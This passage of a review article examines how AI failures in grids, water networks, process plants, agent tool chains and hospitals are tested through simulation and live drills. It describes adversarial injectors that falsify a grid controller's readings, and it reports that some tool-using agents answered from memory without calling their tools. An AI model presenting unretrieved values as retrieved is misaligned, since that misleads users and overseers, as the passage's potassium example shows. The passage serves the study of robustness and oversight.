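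The main obstacle to using such a crew to simulate AI failures is that it needs a moderator. The moderator knows how slow the crew should be in a historical accident, but has no record to steer towards when the failure is new, such as a wrong recommendation from GridOptions. Without steering, the simulated crew would probably find the fault too early, and a utility would overestimate how well its operators catch bad advice. If the moderator did steer the crew, the result would depend on what the designers had told the moderator to expect.

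The simulated operators also receive all information as text, read every message in full, and never look at the wrong screen or get tired on a night shift. If the AI adviser is itself a language model, whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead the simulated operators to believe it.

A simulated crew could still help exercise designers test a script before they book real operators, for instance by checking whether an inject gives away the answer. Xiao and colleagues also want to feed the results into risk calculations for nuclear plants. That would first require a comparison with real people on events whose outcome the model has not read about. The formaldehyde experiments allow such a comparison, since Abbas and colleagues have published their data. If simulated operators, with no moderator, recovered from the tank faults about as fast as the students and struggled as much in the alarm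 flood, there would be some reason to trust simulated results for a fault that nobody has tried yet.

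## Faults injected into simulated grids, water networks and AI agents

Simulated crews are meant to stand in for people so that researchers don't have to hire any. Much other research leaves people out and connects the AI directly to a computer model of a grid, water network or plant. The AI can then fail thousands of times without harming anyone, and researchers can repeat a failure or change one detail of it.

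### How a run works

Most of these tests follow the same loop:

1. The simulator calculates the next state of the physical system, such as the flow on each power line five minutes later.
2. The AI receives readings of that state and chooses an action, such as switching a line or starting a pump.
3. An injector, which is a separate piece of software, interferes at a chosen point. It can alter the readings before they reach the AI, change or block the AI's command, or break a piece of equipment in the model.
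4. The simulator applies the result and calculates the following state, so one mistake can make later decisions harder.
5. The researchers run everything again from the same starting conditions without the injector and compare the two runs.

Running the simulation again without the fault shows how much of the damage the fault caused. If a grid controller overloads a line on a hot afternoon while one of its meters is stuck, replaying the same afternoon with a working meter would show whether it would have overloaded the line anyway. The medical experiments could only estimate how much of the damage their faults caused, and the estimate for the family doctors in Madrid was inconclusive.

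What a simulation tests depends on where the fault is injected. Altering readings tests whether a working AI can handle false data. Breaking equipment tests whether the AI can handle a fault in the plant or, if the simulation contains no AI, whether the plant can withstand the fault by itself. Several of the water simulations below break equipment and contain no AI.

### Misleading a grid controller

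The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) propose measures for AI that manages congestion on power grids. Their work is part of the European project AI4REALNET. They use the usual definitions of robustness, as performance during a disturbance, and resilience, as recovery after it, but they also count preparing for disturbances and adapting to them as resilience.

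The tested AI learned by trial and error from a reward, a number the simulator returns after every five-minute step. In the formulas below, U(k) and D(k) are the rewards at step k of the undisturbed and disturbed runs, and Σ means the sum over all steps.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reward (robustness) | Σ U(k) − Σ D(k) | How much performance the disturbance cost |
| Changed decisions (robustness) | Number of steps at which the AI's action differs from the undisturbed one | How easily the disturbance changes the AI's choices |
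| Survival (robustness) | Number of steps before the grid fails | Whether the AI still prevents a blackout |
| Reward per action (robustness) | Σ D(k) ÷ number of steps at which the AI does anything | Whether the AI has to intervene more often for the same result |
| Area between the curves (resilience) | Σ [D(k) − U(k)] from the start of the disturbance, with half weight for the first and last terms | The depth and length of the dip combined |
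| Degradation time (resilience) | t(lowest) − t(start) | How long performance keeps falling |
| Restoration time (resilience) | t(highest afterwards) − t(lowest) | How long recovery takes |
| Similarity of grid states (resilience) | Σ s(i)s′(i) ÷ [√Σ s(i)² × √Σ s′(i)²], where s and s′ list all the values that describe the grid in the two runs | How closely the grid resembles the undisturbed one, with 1 for the same pattern |

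Tjhay and colleagues express several results as a percentage of the undisturbed run, and some exceed 100%, as if the fault had improved the controller. This is mostly because they measure reward per action, which can rise when the AI acts less often. For example, if an undisturbed AI collects 1,000 points with 100 actions, it earns 10 points per action. If a disturbance leads it to act only 75 times and collect 950 points, its total falls to 95%, but its reward per action rises to 12.7 points, or 127%. The AI also makes imperfect choices when undisturbed, so a false reading will sometimes lead it to a better one by luck. In some steps of these tests, the disturbed run did earn more.

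The researchers built three injectors, which they call perturbation agents, that alter the AI's input but not the true state of the grid.

- The random agent imitates ordinary measurement faults. At each step, with a set probability, it picks one reading of generation, demand or line flow. One time in five it sets the reading to zero, and otherwise it multiplies it by a random factor. The fault lasts half an hour on average.
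- The gradient agent calculates how to nudge every reading so that the AI's preferred action looks less attractive. It stays within 10% of the true values, because earlier research had found that a control centre's data checks miss errors of that size.
- The learned agent is itself an AI that has practised doing damage. It chooses when to strike, and it can either make changes of up to 10% or overwrite as many as three readings with zero or a very large number.

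The tests ran in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator used in a series of competitions in which AI runs a power network. The grid was a standard test network with 14 buses, the points where lines meet. Each figure is the average of 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated operation.

| Injector | Survival, compared with the undisturbed run | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Degradation time, in steps | Restoration time, in steps |
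|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault per step | About 95% | 6.1 | 479 | 527 |
| Random, 40% chance | Above 90% | 14.8 | 436 | 481 |
| Gradient | Above 90% | 1.7 | 476 | 467 |
| Learned | Below 30% | 53.4 | 424 | 518 |

A 95% score means that a grid that would have lasted 1,000 steps failed after about 950. The AI switched more often to keep the grid running that long, so its reward per action fell well below the undisturbed level. Under the gradient agent, reward per action exceeded 120% while total reward stayed above 90%, so the AI probably acted less often.

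The gap between 95% and under 30% is the most useful result because the tests differed only in which readings were falsified and when. A utility that tested this AI with random sensor errors alone would have concluded that it was nearly immune to bad data. The researchers also used the gradient agent's results to map which readings most easily change the AI's decisions, including line flows and the demand at one substation. A grid company could use this map to decide which meters to protect first.

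The resilience figures are less convincing. Performance fell for 424 to 480 steps with every injector, although one of them caused early blackouts. A blackout ends the run, so these times probably cover only the dips that the grid survived. The injectors differed more in how long the grid's state took to return to its closest match with the undisturbed run. This took 1,057 steps on average (more than three and a half days) after the learned agent's attacks, compared with 288 to 452 steps for the other injectors.

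Tjhay and colleagues describe an AI that advises a dispatcher, who can accept the advice, ask for an explanation or look for another solution. Their test has no dispatcher, and the simulator carries out whatever the AI chooses, so the figure of under 30% applies to an AI acting alone. A dispatcher or a simple data check might also catch some of the learned agent's changes, such as a busy line that suddenly reads zero. The paper does not separate these from the subtle changes, so we cannot tell how much of the damage a dispatcher would prevent.

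Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, injected an error into the AI's knowledge of the grid itself, which Tjhay and colleagues did not do. Their AI turns down solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps when a neighbourhood's cables or voltages approach their limits. The simulation combines a real grid layout from a company in northern Germany with invented demand for a future year at quarter-hour intervals. The AI can observe and control only a tenth of the connection points.

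With accurate information, the AI reduced the total size of the limit violations by 98.9%, and realistic noise in the readings made almost no difference. The researchers then trained another version on a faulty copy of the grid, in which the electrical properties of each line were wrong by a random amount, typically about 5%, and tested it on the correct grid. It did worse but still removed most of the violations. The fault is realistic because companies often have poor records of old cables. It is easier to test for in a simulation, where the researchers define the correct grid, than on a company's own network, where there is no perfect copy to compare with.

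Hoppe and colleagues treated each quarter-hour as a separate case, so an unresolved overload at noon had no effect at 12:15. Their results cover only robustness.

### Which water simulations include an AI

Most of the water research uses EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The user describes the pipes, pumps, tanks and customers' demand, and EPANET calculates how water moves through the pressurised network. *ACWA* (2023), which describes a laboratory water testbed, explains that EPANET also tracks water quality.

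EPANET makes two simplifications that matter for failure injection. In its usual mode, it assumes that customers always receive the water they ask for, so if a pump fails, the calculated pressure drops but every simulated tap keeps running at full flow. *A Dynamic Simulation-Optimization Model for Adaptive Management of Urban Water Distribution System* (2014) therefore recommends a pressure-driven calculation when pressure may run short. The standard program also tracks only one substance at a time, so tracking chlorine together with acidity and disinfection by-products requires an extension, according to *AquaSense-ICS* (2026).

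BATADAL (the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) is the best-known source of simulated attack data. It uses C-Town, a model water network with 388 junctions, seven tanks and 11 pumps. Researchers used BATADAL to develop and compare software that detects manipulation of the control system from sensor and process data. Some detectors compare the readings with a hydraulic model, while others learn normal operation and flag departures from it. Because the detectors raise alarms but don't operate the pumps, BATADAL tests whether AI can detect attacks, but not whether an AI controller would cause failures.

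After an alarm, someone has to work out the cause. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests that step on the C-Town water network. The researchers injected cyberattacks, equipment faults and sensor faults, along with harmless events such as a rise in demand. For each event they kept one record of what happened in the pipes and another of what the control room would have seen. They also injected look-alikes, such as a pump trip that resembles an attacker's false "pump stopped" signal.

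The fast AI screen is a commercial model that needs no training on past incidents. It scored 0.62 to 0.64, where 1 means naming every cause correctly, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for a set of hand-written rules. It also scored 0.36 to 0.42 higher than a conventionally trained classifier on event types missing from that classifier's training data. It answered in about a second, but a slower language model still had to review concealed attacks.

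The software discarded and replaced any case in which the injected event did not yet show in the data, for example because a faulty sensor still read almost correctly. This is reasonable for a test of diagnosis, which needs visible symptoms. But it excludes the early days of a slow drift, such as that of the chlorine sensor in the invented tabletop, when finding the fault would help most.

*Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu, 2026) describes another platform, WaCSim, which links EPANET models to an emulated industrial communication network. Researchers can use it to attack the messages between controllers and to compare control architectures and defences. The paper's own, simpler study stops a pump for four or twelve hours in two small example networks and follows the consequences for the rest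 of a 48-hour simulation, using the pressure-driven calculation. Varying demand, the level of the water source, the start time and the response gave 192 runs with an outage, each paired with an otherwise identical run without one.

In each pair of runs, pressures and tank levels had to agree to within a centimetre until the outage began, and the pump had to stay shut, with almost no flow, for the whole outage. Early versions failed these checks. In one network, an ordinary control rule that starts the pump when the tank runs low restarted it in the middle of the simulated outage. An attempt to block that rule changed the tank level before the outage began. Both versions ran without an error message, so someone reading only the results would not have known that the simulated fault differed from the one described. All 192 final pairs passed both checks.

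In the smaller network, the twelve-hour outages left an average of 405 cubic metres of demand unmet across runs with and without countermeasures. The shortfall was 819 cubic metres with no response, 732 with an 8% cut in demand, 68 with the outage halved, and zero with both measures. The larger network met all demand in every run.

After every outage, the network went back to delivering as much water as its undisturbed partner, but its pressures often still differed. They returned to within half a metre of the partner's (engineers measure pressure as the height of a column of water) for at least an hour in 129 of the 192 runs. They later drifted out of that range in 65 runs, and in only 103 did they return and stay there until the end. A manager who watched only customer supply could therefore declare the incident over while the tanks and pumps were still behaving differently from the partner's.

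The study used no AI, only the networks' built-in rules. Its results could still apply to an AI scheduler that stopped a pump by mistake, because a network responds to a stopped pump the same way whatever the cause. They do not show whether a scheduler would make that mistake or how long it would persist.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) puts an AI controller into EPANET. The controller reads tank levels, pressures and estimated demand, then decides which pumps to run. Over 20 test runs, it met demand and avoided overflowing tanks better than simple rules did, including the network's default ones. The researchers injected no faults. Salaorni's 2021 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, cited in *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026), combines an AI controller with a network under cyberattack.

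| Simulation | What the researchers inject | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | Attacks on the control system | Software that detects attacks |
| Mu and colleagues | Attacks, equipment faults, sensor faults and harmless events | AI that names the cause of an alarm |
| WaCSim | Attacks on an emulated communication network | Control architectures and defences |
| Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu | Pump outages | The network and its built-in rules |
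| Salaorni and colleagues | Nothing | An AI pump controller |
| Salaorni's thesis | Cyberattacks | An AI controller |

### Language models that repair a plant

In other experiments, a language model has to respond to a plant fault. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated mixing plant that fills three tanks and empties them in turn into a fourth. The researchers simulated a blocked pipe, and the model had to recognise the blockage from the sensor readings and compensate by raising the pump's power.

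A digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant, checks every action before it takes effect. The model proposes settings for the valves and pump, the twin calculates what would happen, and fixed rules approve or reject the result. After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and tries again. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 12 to 15 of the 15 expected actions right, depending on how the researchers described the plant. A plain-language description worked at least as well as engineering diagrams and better than simulation code.

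Gill and colleagues describe a safety system that shuts the plant down or calls for a person when the model runs out of attempts. In the pseudocode for the program they evaluated, however, the model's last action goes to the plant even though the rules have just rejected it. The success rates alone would not reveal this difference. A utility testing such a system should deliberately use up the model's attempts and check which actions, if any, reach the pumps.

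*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's work. One model now chooses which operating state to aim for, and another chooses the equipment settings. If the checks approve nothing in time, a fallback takes over. The researchers injected five faults into the mixing plant and three into a simulated chemical reactor, and ran each fault ten times with each of two small, inexpensive models. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten.

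| Plant | Injected fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant | Blocked pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing plant | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor | Fouling that blocks cooling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

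The paper's totals for the mixing plant (60 of 60 and 51 of 60) are higher than the sums of these rows, probably because they include ten runs without a fault.

In the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini never left out a valve or pump it needed, but it activated extra ones. With the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations were unnecessary, mostly because it turned on the main pump after the plan had chosen a route that avoided it. With the faulty sensor, the planning model took a detour even though the normal route still worked.

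The stuck valve shows why the AI and the whole system need separate scores. GPT-4o-mini failed six times out of ten, largely because it kept proposing settings that the twin rejected until it had used up its five attempts. Those settings never reached the reactor, and a preprogrammed controller took over. Vyas and colleagues count these runs as failures because they are testing whether the model can do the job. For a plant manager, the system works as intended when it rejects a proposal and falls back safely, although needing the fallback six times out of ten would be a high rate.

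In this second study, the language models did not have to find the fault, because the researchers assumed that monitoring software had already identified it. The twin simulated the plant with that fault included. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the twin can only check actions against faults that somebody has modelled beforehand. A wrong diagnosis would be just as serious. If the monitor reported a blockage when the pipe was leaking, the twin would test each action on a blocked pipe and might approve more pump power, which would worsen the leak. The twin protects the plant from the language models' bad proposals, and injecting a wrong diagnosis would test whether the system has any safeguard against this other kind of error.

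### When an agent's tools and messages fail

An AI agent in a hospital or utility would depend on other software, such as a patient database or a log of pump readings. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built MCP-Injector, which sits between the agent and the tool and can produce six kinds of fault:

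- a small mistake, with a few characters changed
- a wrong answer in the right format
- an answer of the wrong type, such as a number where the agent expects text
- an error message
- a reply that arrives 30 seconds late
- no reply at all

The researchers based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects that provide MCP tools, using a language model to sort the reported failures. Error messages made up 71% of the mix, and faults that silently corrupt an answer made up 19%. In 91% of cases the fault was permanent, so trying again would not help. The true share of brief faults is probably higher, because people are less likely to report problems that go away.

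They then gave 25 tasks to two open models, one with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 120 billion, in three software frameworks. They ran every task with faults, with the injector in place but inactive, and with no injector, and repeated each combination three times. The inactive condition confirmed that the injector itself did not disturb the agents.

Faults cut the average task-completion score, as judged by another language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, though most agents still finished and submitted an answer. The larger of two models from the same family kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the comparison is too uncertain to rule out a real advantage for either. The larger model finished 91.1% of its faulty runs and the smaller one 95.6%, a difference that could be chance. The choice of framework seemed to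 matter more than model size, but Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence for that only suggestive.

Some agents scored well on the task without using the tools. In a unit-conversion task, one run calculated every answer from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for task fulfilment but 1.2 for tool use. This happened in 6% of the runs with injected faults, and almost as often without faults. It is harmless when converting miles to kilometres, but a hospital agent that reported a plausible potassium level without reaching the laboratory system would be dangerous, and it would still score well on a test that measured only the fluency and completeness of its answer.

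Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, delayed, dropped, shortened or corrupted messages between cooperating AI agents across more than 29,000 runs, on tasks such as online shopping and software repair. About 80% of the 15,882 runs that received a fault ended in failure. Where the records were complete enough to tell, one failure in five was silent, meaning that the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76% when part of a message's content was missing and zero when evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. This matches the difference between outages and silent failures in a control room, because a missing message attracts attention and a shortened one looks normal.

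Zhou and colleagues define failure strictly. In one of their examples, the final answer was correct, but they counted the run as a failure because the evidence for the answer was lost during the run. Some of the silent failures are therefore correct answers that nobody could have verified. This standard is sensible for a drug dose, but it means the percentages are not rates of wrong answers.

The connections between the agents strongly affected how often faulty runs succeeded. In two of the three arrangements, evidence passed along a single route, and about 3% of faulty runs succeeded. The third arrangement also sent a copy directly to the agent that made the final decision, and 53% succeeded. Changing the arrangement in this way rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, whereas changing the language model rescued at most 4.5%. Part of the advantage came from the test design, because the injector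 never put faults into the extra copy. When the same fault reached every route, the researchers' recovery method also failed.

If a chlorine sensor gives bad readings, a water utility can still check the level with a hand test, but a second screen that displays the same sensor's data would repeat the error.

Delays can grow as they pass between agents. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, added a single one-second delay to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The job took 48 or 59 seconds longer on average, depending on where they put the delay. The median increase was only 14 or 7 seconds, so a few very long runs evidently raised the averages.

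Part of that increase may be unrelated to the delay, because a language model can take a different path through the same task each time, even when nothing is disturbed. In the pump study, by contrast, paired runs agreed to about 13 decimal places before the outage. Agents therefore need many runs both with and without the fault before a difference can be attributed to it. Seyedghorban and colleagues ran each of their 30 tasks five times per condition.

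### What repetition buys and what it leaves out

Computer runs are much easier to repeat than exercises that involve staff. The water network, the slowest simulation in Salaorni and colleagues' collection, took about 73 seconds per run on an ordinary laptop chip, so a thousand runs would take about 20 hours. MCP-Injector's 1,350 runs took 58 hours, while the Imperial College study of intensive care needed 38 physicians to produce 228 trials.

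Simulation is most useful for searching for harmful faults. An exercise designer has to guess which fault will cause harm, and the grid results show that random guesses can be badly misleading. A learned injector can try one false reading after another until it finds a combination that brings the grid down, which would take more trials than volunteers would tolerate. Simulation also makes slow faults practical to test, since a single run can cover four weeks of grid operation. Repeated EPANET runs could vary how fast the chlorine sensor drifts and the interval between hand tests, to show which neighbourhoods would lose protection first.

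Suppose a technician at the treatment plant tests the water every seven days and reports any difference above 0.3 milligrams per litre between the test and the sensor. If the sensor drifts by 0.05 a day, the test on day 7 finds a difference of 0.35, when the true level is still 0.85. If it drifts by 0.02 a day, the difference passes 0.3 on day 16 and the test on day 21 finds it, when the true level is 0.78. Weekly testing looks sufficient in both cases, but the calculation assumes that someone believes the result, and in the invented tabletop the technician suspects the test kit.

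That assumption is the main thing missing from all the simulations in this section. Results for the grid AI may be too pessimistic because there is no dispatcher to refuse its advice. The mixing plant simulation leaves out the tired operator who overrides the twin, so its results may be too optimistic. Extra runs would not correct either error, because every run repeats it. A later section covers what a given number of runs can prove.

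The simulations also simplify the physics. Failures have far fewer places to spread in a 14-bus grid than in a national one, and Hoppe and colleagues excluded extreme voltages because protective equipment would normally deal with them. Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu worked with networks of 9 and 92 junctions and did not model water quality, so their runs cannot show whether low pressure let contamination in. Salaorni and colleagues warn that success in their simulations does not guarantee success in a real system. Results that depend on the order of events, such as a control rule restarting a pump, are more likely to carry over to a real network than exact volumes or survival times.

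Cheap simulation runs are therefore most useful for choosing which scenarios to test with people. A grid company could take the attacks that a learned injector found, discard those with impossible readings, and show the AI's resulting advice to operators in a simulator. Control-room research still lacks an experiment like this, in which the wrong advice is known to cause a blackout if an operator accepts it.

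## Live drills without the system, and failures that really happened

An operator who rejects an AI's advice still has to run the grid, and a doctor who ignores a risk score still has to assess the patient. Nearly every plan for a failed AI therefore falls back on people doing the work manually, as does official guidance for plant operators. The most direct way to find out whether that fallback exists is to take the system away and watch how people manage without it.

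Hospitals practise working without their systems more openly than utilities do, though their drills rarely mention AI. The drills take the electronic health record or the whole network offline, which also removes any AI inside the record, so a ward practising on paper also works without its sepsis alerts.

### Hospitals that practise without their computers

Johns Hopkins Medicine ran a drill called Operation Unplugged across its six hospitals and other member organisations. In the scenario, IT staff noticed suspicious activity on the network and cut every internet connection to protect it. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*, the drill had 600 active participants, 30 evaluators and controllers, and more than 40 command centres. Participants had over four months to prepare. In that time they printed telephone numbers,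 backed up patient records and decided when to use systems such as overhead paging.

Even with that much notice, they found gaps:

- Sibley Memorial Hospital had trouble reaching its physicians, and participants asked for a list of all their mobile numbers.
- Howard County General Hospital found gaps in communication that its command team had to fix.
- The outpatient practices had to decide on the third day whether seeing patients was still safe, because test results that nobody could open were piling up.
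- Johns Hopkins Bayview needed a plan for extra staff and a long recovery.

Johns Hopkins calls this a full-scale drill, but it seems closer to a functional exercise. The participants it describes mostly worked in command centres, and Sibley's IT director said the hospital had continued normal operations. The drill tested whether leaders could manage an outage more than whether nurses could chart on paper for three days. Johns Hopkins also wrote the account itself and published it before the after-action report came out.

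*Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes how a German university hospital rehearsed the first three days of a complete IT failure after a cyberattack. Staff first spent eight months examining every process that depended on computers and writing paper fallbacks where needed. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computing centre then took part in the exercise while the hospital's command team directed the response. The preparation may have been as useful as the exercise, since a list of every process that needs a computer also shows where a hospital depends on AI.

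Smaller drills can take place closer to the bedside. The California Hospital Association's *Ready When the Lights Go Out* (2025) describes a programme that ran unannounced drills in one inpatient unit and two outpatient clinics. Staff had to switch to downtime procedures and contact the IT service desk. A separate assessment found that staff did not know where to find the paper forms or the downtime computer, how to log in to that computer, or what it could not do. Only 43% agreed that they were comfortable charting on paper.

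The amount of notice changes what a drill tests. A hospital with four months to prepare will print its telephone list, so the drill shows whether the list is useful, but only an unannounced drill shows whether the hospital already had a printed list.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego took the computers away from a physician treating simulated patients. Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, describe an intensive care unit with three mannequins and an actor. While the physician was with the second patient, an overhead announcement reported that the network was down. Each patient needed something that usually depends on it:

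- The first was bleeding internally after surgery, and neither scans nor blood matching were available. The physician had to find the bleeding with a bedside ultrasound, give universal donor blood and persuade a surgeon to operate without a scan.
- The second needed dialysis, but the record of his usual treatment was out of reach. He also wanted to know what the announcement meant for him.
- The third had a diabetic emergency, and the treatment lowered his potassium until his heart stopped. The laboratory could not report potassium levels, so the physician had to work out the cause from other signs.
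- The fourth needed a breathing tube, and her nurse could not page anyone else who could insert it.

The physician managed all four with little prompting, but was a trained intensive care specialist who had already worked through a real ransomware attack. Even so, the physician did not immediately suspect a cyberattack when the systems went down. Because the exercise involved only one person and took place at a conference, it shows that the scenario can be run but not how well physicians cope with it.

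Its most useful feature is that the patients compete for attention. The fourth patient takes the physician out of the room while the first gets worse. The physician remarked that most simulations involve one patient, whereas juggling several is closer to ordinary intensive care. *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* describes another simulation, which recreated a night shift on a six-bed ward. Actors played three of the patients, and the other three existed only on the central monitor. A real nurse who knew the plan played a colleague, and the virtual patients gave that colleague a reason to leave the participant alone. The same setup would suit a drill in which an AI system fails silently.

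Hospitals could fall back on a portable system instead of paper. UC San Diego is developing Project CRASHCART, a portable replacement for a hospital's IT system, and planned to test it in rooms at the same simulation centre. Such a system could restore records and messages during an attack, but staff would still need to know whether the risk scores were also restored and whether the data behind them were complete.

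### What live drills found that discussion had missed

A system switch failed at Toronto's University Health Network (UHN) on 9 January 2023, causing an outage. UHN changed its response plan and later tested the changes in a tabletop exercise with nearly 50 leaders. In the scenario UHN describes, the hospitals are full and the operating rooms are booked when staff lose access to the health record at 11 am. The leaders drew three lessons about command: declare the emergency early, communicate regularly, and keep to the agreed channels for decisions. No nurse had to chart on paper during the exercise, so it could not show whether nurses were able to.

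A discussion can still uncover a missing skill. Aspirus Health, an American hospital group, held five regional tabletops and learned that many team members had never practised with paper records, according to *When systems go dark* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also learned that several departments need copies of the same order, so it went back to duplicate and triplicate forms. The result may differ from Toronto's simply because different people took part.

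A discussion cannot easily reproduce the way work piles up. Players at a table can say they would telephone the surgeon, and the facilitator moves on. In San Diego, the physician had to wait for blood and surgeons while other patients deteriorated, and at Johns Hopkins the unread test results became a safety problem only on the third day. None of these organisations ran the same scenario as both a discussion and a drill, so the comparison is between different hospitals with different aims.

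Real outages also last longer than any of these exercises. Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026) reports that disruption after a major IT or cyber incident lasts more than four weeks on average. The same article mentions a 48-hour exercise at Suncoast Health, and the German exercise covered 72 hours. A hospital can get through three days on goodwill, overtime and postponed operations, but these are running out by the third week.

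Drills inside one organisation also leave out its neighbours. In May 2021 a ransomware attack disabled four hospitals in the San Diego area for a month. Their organisation accounted for about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* examines the effects on two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. If several hospitals share a supplier's AI model and it fails everywhere at once, they cannot send patients to each other, and a drill at one hospital would not reveal this.

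Staff in real outages improvise, sometimes in ways a plan would have to forbid. *When all computers shut down* reports that an Irish orthopaedic service used printed scans, secure messages and occasionally WhatsApp to move patients during an attack. It notes that Israeli data security law prohibits using WhatsApp this way. Nurses at an Austin hospital in the Ascension chain, which lost its computers to a cyberattack in May 2024, called an emergency meeting with their chief nursing officer and brought a table listing what was not working. National Nurses United's *Hard Reboot* reports that a new committee there is now standardising the binders of paper forms. A no-notice drill on a single ward might have started that work before the attack.

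### Whether people can still do the work

Forms and telephone lists are of little use if staff have lost the skill the AI replaced. The best-known evidence on such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for polyps in the bowel and removes those that could become cancer. AI can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth.

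Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. A date-based rule switched the AI on or off automatically each day, so the same doctors sometimes worked with it and sometimes without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction and the roughly three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for doctors getting used to it.

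The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The main objection is that AI was not the only change. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that a heavier workload could have lowered detection on its own. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience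 could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

The paper's own figures partly support this doubt. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If the AI had only made doctors worse at working without it, the aided examinations should have beaten the earlier unaided rate. Something else in the second period, such as workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered both the aided and unaided rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already lost some skill.

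Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9, which could be chance, among the 14 men. It fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, which happens when an unusually good period returns to normal. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before. Replying to letters about the paper, the researchers described it as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

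A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
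|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a relative fall as large as the Polish one, although the two teams counted different things and the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

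Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to an outage, when staff lose the AI suddenly and still have the habits they formed with it, but the Polish study is the weaker evidence. Together, the two studies leave open the possibility that skills dip in the first days or weeks without AI, when a hospital would be relying on its fallback.

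Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. They reason that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, which becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work with it switched off. The Polish centres were in effect doing this already. A hospital can run this kind of live drill every week by switching a detection aid off on set dates, while a qualified doctor examines every patient.

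There are warnings for grid and water operators, such as the one from CISA and ASD's ACSC, but apparently no comparable measurements. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that automation had weakened airline pilots' manual flying. Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study because clinics already record a result for every examination. A water utility could create a similar record by having operators, on one shift a month, write down the chlorine dose they would choose before the adviser displays its own. If the gap between the two doses widened over a year, the utility would have to find out whether the adviser had improved or the operators had got worse.

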